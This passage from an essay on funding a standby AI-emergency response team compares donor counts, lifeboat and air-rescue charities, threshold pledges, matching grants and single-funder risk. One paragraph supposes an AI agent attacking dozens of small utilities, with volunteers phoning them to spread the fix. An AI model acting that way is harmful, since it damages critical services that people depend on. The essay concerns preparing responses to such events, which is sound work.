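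Sempere has had doubts too. After a trial run during Iranian attacks on Israel, he wrote that he felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than about doing anything about it. Joel Becker, who offered the project $5,000, worried that nobody would respond if somebody raised the alarm. He also recalled, without much confidence, that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted any such team to have an exceptionally strong leader.

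Sentinel's main example of what outsiders can do is VaccinateCA. As rai and Sempere point out, nobody had the job of telling people where to find spare doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and some were going to waste. In early 2021 VaccinateCA's volunteers fixed this, without anyone's permission, by phoning Californian pharmacies to ask which had vaccine and publishing the answers.

But VaccinateCA had no standing team. Its volunteers came together nearly a year into the pandemic, so their success supports assembling a team during a crisis at least as strongly as keeping one ready. It may also be an unrepresentative example, because people remember the volunteer projects that worked. Donors can also move quickly once a crisis has begun. Fast Grants, which a few wealthy donors started in April 2020, gave out more than $50 million for COVID-19 research and made many of its decisions within 48 hours.

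Epidemic Forecasting's experience suggests otherwise, though the only evidence is its organisers' own account. They reported that it worked because its core members already knew one another, and that it was short of people who could both do research and manage a project. Introducing people and finding managers in advance costs little and is probably the most valuable thing a donor-funded reserve could do.

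In an AI emergency, volunteers would have no legal authority and no right to access anyone's servers, but they could do what VaccinateCA did and collect information that nobody else was collecting. If an AI agent attacked dozens of small utilities, for example, volunteers could phone them, find out which had got their pumps working again, and pass the method on to the rest. This work would help professional responders but could not replace them.

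### The sum for small donors

Suppose Sentinel hired a head of response and ran three drills every year, at a cost of $195,000. If each donor gave $10 a month, or $120 a year, it would need

$195,000 / $120 = 1,625 donors.

That is 41% of Sentinel's readers in November 2025. Only 39 readers, or 1%, were paying anything. They gave $26,100 a year in total, about $56 a month each, although they got nothing that other readers didn't get free.

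| Monthly gift | Donors needed | Share of readers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,625 | 41% |
| $25 | 650 | 17% |
| $56 | about 290 | 7% |
| $100 | 163 | 4% |

A few hundred committed supporters are a more realistic goal than a large number of small donors. If new readers gave at the same rate as existing ones, every thousand would bring in about $6,600 a year, and Sentinel would need about 29,000 more. That is conceivable, since its readership had just grown sevenfold in a year, but the keenest supporters probably signed up first, so new readers may give less.

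Donors also leave. If 30% of the 1,625 stopped giving each year, Sentinel would have to recruit nearly 490 new donors a year to keep the same number, which takes money and staff time.

Even among the smaller gifts to Sentinel, most of the money has come from a few donors. Manifund lists 19 donations to Sentinel's appeal for early 2025, totalling $17,940. Most were $150 or less, but one gift of $10,000 made up more than half the total. A later appeal on the same site raised $50,705 towards a goal of $1.5 million, and $50,000 of that came from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander.

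The $195,000 would also buy very little professional help, since it covers only one manager and some drills. In the earlier retainer example, twenty AI specialists with four drills a year cost $1.08 million in a quiet year. Covering that would take 9,000 donors at $10 a month, and the illustrative $20 million team would need about 167,000 donors.

### Lifeboats and rescue helicopters

Some rescue services have far more donors than that. The Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI) has run lifeboats around Britain and Ireland since 1824, mostly with volunteer crews. It has more than 230 stations and an income of over £200 million a year, nearly all from private sources.

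Rega, the Swiss air rescue service, has more than 3.6 million patrons, equal to about 40% of the country's population. A single adult pays 40 francs a year. The patrons cover well over half of Rega's costs, and most of the rest comes from insurers, who pay for individual missions. Sentinel would also need about 40% of its readers to pay $10 a month. Rega has spent some sixty years recruiting its patrons, starting in the mid-1960s, when it was nearly bankrupt and the government had refused it a subsidy.

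Each year, RNLI lifeboats launch about 9,000 times and Rega organises around 20,000 missions. Most people on the coast have seen a lifeboat go out, and most Swiss skiers have seen a red helicopter. The crews would be on standby even if callouts were rare, but because callouts are frequent, donors regularly see what they are paying for.

If an insurer won't pay for a patron's rescue, Rega can also waive the bill, which may be thousands of francs. It has no legal duty to do so, but the possibility gives people a selfish reason to join, which reduces free riding. The RNLI rescues anyone without charge, so it can't offer the same incentive.

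The RNLI relies more on legacies, the gifts people leave in their wills, which provide well over half of its income. Legacies are an excellent way to pay for idle capacity because they don't depend on that year's news. But they usually come from people who have cared about a charity for decades. Sentinel is only a few years old, so it would be unwise to expect much from wills before the 2050s.

Popular support can protect a charity from political attacks. In July 2021, after the politician Nigel Farage criticised the RNLI for rescuing migrants in the English Channel, its online donations rose from about £7,000 a day to more than £200,000. A public agency such as CISA has no similar way to raise money when it is attacked, because politicians control its budget.

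Watch Duty, an American charity that sends free wildfire alerts, charges members for extras such as a live tracker of firefighting aircraft, according to its *Donate* page. It says it has more than 16 million users a year, so it could find 1,625 donors by persuading about one user in 10,000. An AI team could copy some of this by offering small clinics and utilities free warnings and selling members a yearly security check.

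But frequent useful work doesn't guarantee a steady income. The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet for vulnerable and infected computers and sends free daily reports to the organisations that own them. It costs $400,000 a month to run, and paying for it reliably is "a major challenge", according to its *Alliance Funding Flyer 2025* (2025). Network engineers value the reports, but most people have never heard of them. An AI response team would probably be in the same position, at least until it had handled a widely reported emergency.

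### Pledges that bind only if others give

A donor who gives $5,000 to a team that needs $195,000 may achieve nothing if too few others give. A threshold pledge removes that risk because the donor pays only if total pledges reach a set amount. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way.

Threshold pledges reduce free riding only when each donor's pledge matters to whether the team is funded. Suppose six foundations would each value a working team at $50,000 a year, and each thinks that any of the others is 80% likely to pledge. The organiser could ask each for $32,500 and go ahead only if all six pledge, or ask each for $39,000 and go ahead if at least five do.

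| | All six must pledge | Five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from pledging | $5,700 | $8,100 |
| Expected gain from refusing | $0 | $16,400 |
| Chance that the team gets its money | 26% | 66% |

If the organiser needs all six, a foundation that refuses ends the project, so it does better by pledging. If five are enough, it does better by refusing and hoping that the others pay. But the stricter rule is much likelier to fail, because a single refusal is enough to sink it. (The 66% is also optimistic, since foundations that worked through these sums would be less likely to pledge.)

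With 1,625 small donors, one person's pledge almost never decides whether the team gets its money. A threshold pledge still protects each donor from wasting $120, but it gives them little reason to contribute rather than leave the job to others. Threshold pledges therefore suit a handful of foundations or companies better than a crowd. The six AI companies in the earlier pool example could use one. Five of them would only break even without the sixth, so they could credibly threaten to abandon the plan if it didn't join.

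The experimental evidence for refunds is encouraging but modest. In laboratory games, groups are generally more likely to reach a target when players get their money back if the group falls short. John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested this with real donors, writing to 3,000 Florida households to raise money for university computers. Promising a refund increased donations by about 20%. Telling people that the university already had 67% of the money, rather than 10%, increased donations nearly sixfold. So a response team might gain more from finding a large first donor than from perfecting its refund policy.

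The economist Alexander Tabarrok has proposed going further and, if the campaign fails, paying a small bonus to everyone who pledged. People who expect failure then have a reason to pledge, which makes failure less likely. In laboratory experiments he ran with Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, bonuses for early pledges helped more campaigns succeed. But the organiser needs enough cash to pay the bonuses, and a new charity may not have it.

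Some AI safety funders already make their gifts conditional. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in recommended grants as matching pledges, which recipients receive only as outside donors give (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). One aim is to make recipients less dependent on the fund. The fund kept the matching programme for 2026 (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

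Matching poorly suits a team that needs a minimum sum to exist. If a funder matches gifts one to one and outsiders give $30,000, the team receives $60,000, which won't pay a $150,000 salary. A threshold pledge would return the money if the total fell short, so donors could use it elsewhere. But matching does attract extra gifts. In a large field experiment by Dean Karlan and John List, offering a match raised 19% more per letter sent, and a three-to-one match worked no better than a one-to-one match.

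Either method may get a team through only its first year. If the threshold applied every year, a team that slipped from 1,625 donors to 1,600 would lose all its funding over a shortfall of 1.5%. Organisers could avoid this by asking for three-year pledges at the start and letting the team continue on a smaller budget after that.

### Relying on one large funder

One rich donor could easily pay for a small response team. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided all the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and twelve people advised on where it should go. A head of response and three drills would have cost less than 0.6% of that round. The fund expected to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in 2026, also from Tallinn.

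The fund supported Sentinel in 2024, but its published list for 2025 has no grant for Sentinel's own work. It is unclear whether Sentinel applied. The list does include $706,000 for Kulveit's research group, nearly half of it as a matching pledge. So at least one large funder trusts Kulveit with more money for research than ALERT had requested for emergency response.

ALERT had expected to rely on FTX but lost its grant before its work had really begun. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received FTX money, later agreed to pay about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. A response team that had already spent such a grant on salaries could have gone bankrupt repaying it.

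The Shadowserver Foundation had a similar shock, although its sponsor was financially healthy. Cisco, the network equipment maker, had been its largest backer for years and housed its computers. When Cisco withdrew in early 2020, Shadowserver had to find new money and move its data centre within months. Other technology companies helped, partly because they used its reports. A team that had never responded to an emergency would have fewer supporters to ask for help.

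Having several funders makes a team only slightly safer than having one, unless the team also has savings. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and decides independently. A team with five equal funders will lose two or more in about 8% of years, so if it can survive the loss of only one, it is hardly safer than a team with a single funder. With enough savings to survive the loss of two, it would be in danger in less than 1% of years. These risks could be higher if the funders made their fortunes in the same industry, because they may lose money in the same year.

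A large donor also has influence over the team. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so a team that relied on him would have to convince people that it could freely investigate an Anthropic model. Gifts from AI companies or their employees, who are among the most likely donors, would raise the same problem. Publishing the donors' names would help, and so would having a board that donors could not dismiss.

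Sempere wrote that he would prefer a small project that could last more or less forever to a larger one that "lives or dies" by a big funder's word, though he wondered whether this was the right way to think about it. A large gift paid in advance would avoid the choice. At a 4% yearly return, an endowment of about $4.9 million would produce $195,000 a year indefinitely. But a ten-year grant of just under $2 million is probably better value, because nobody knows what an AI response team should look like in 2060. If the donor paid the full grant at the start, the donor's later bankruptcy or change of mind would not by itself end the team.
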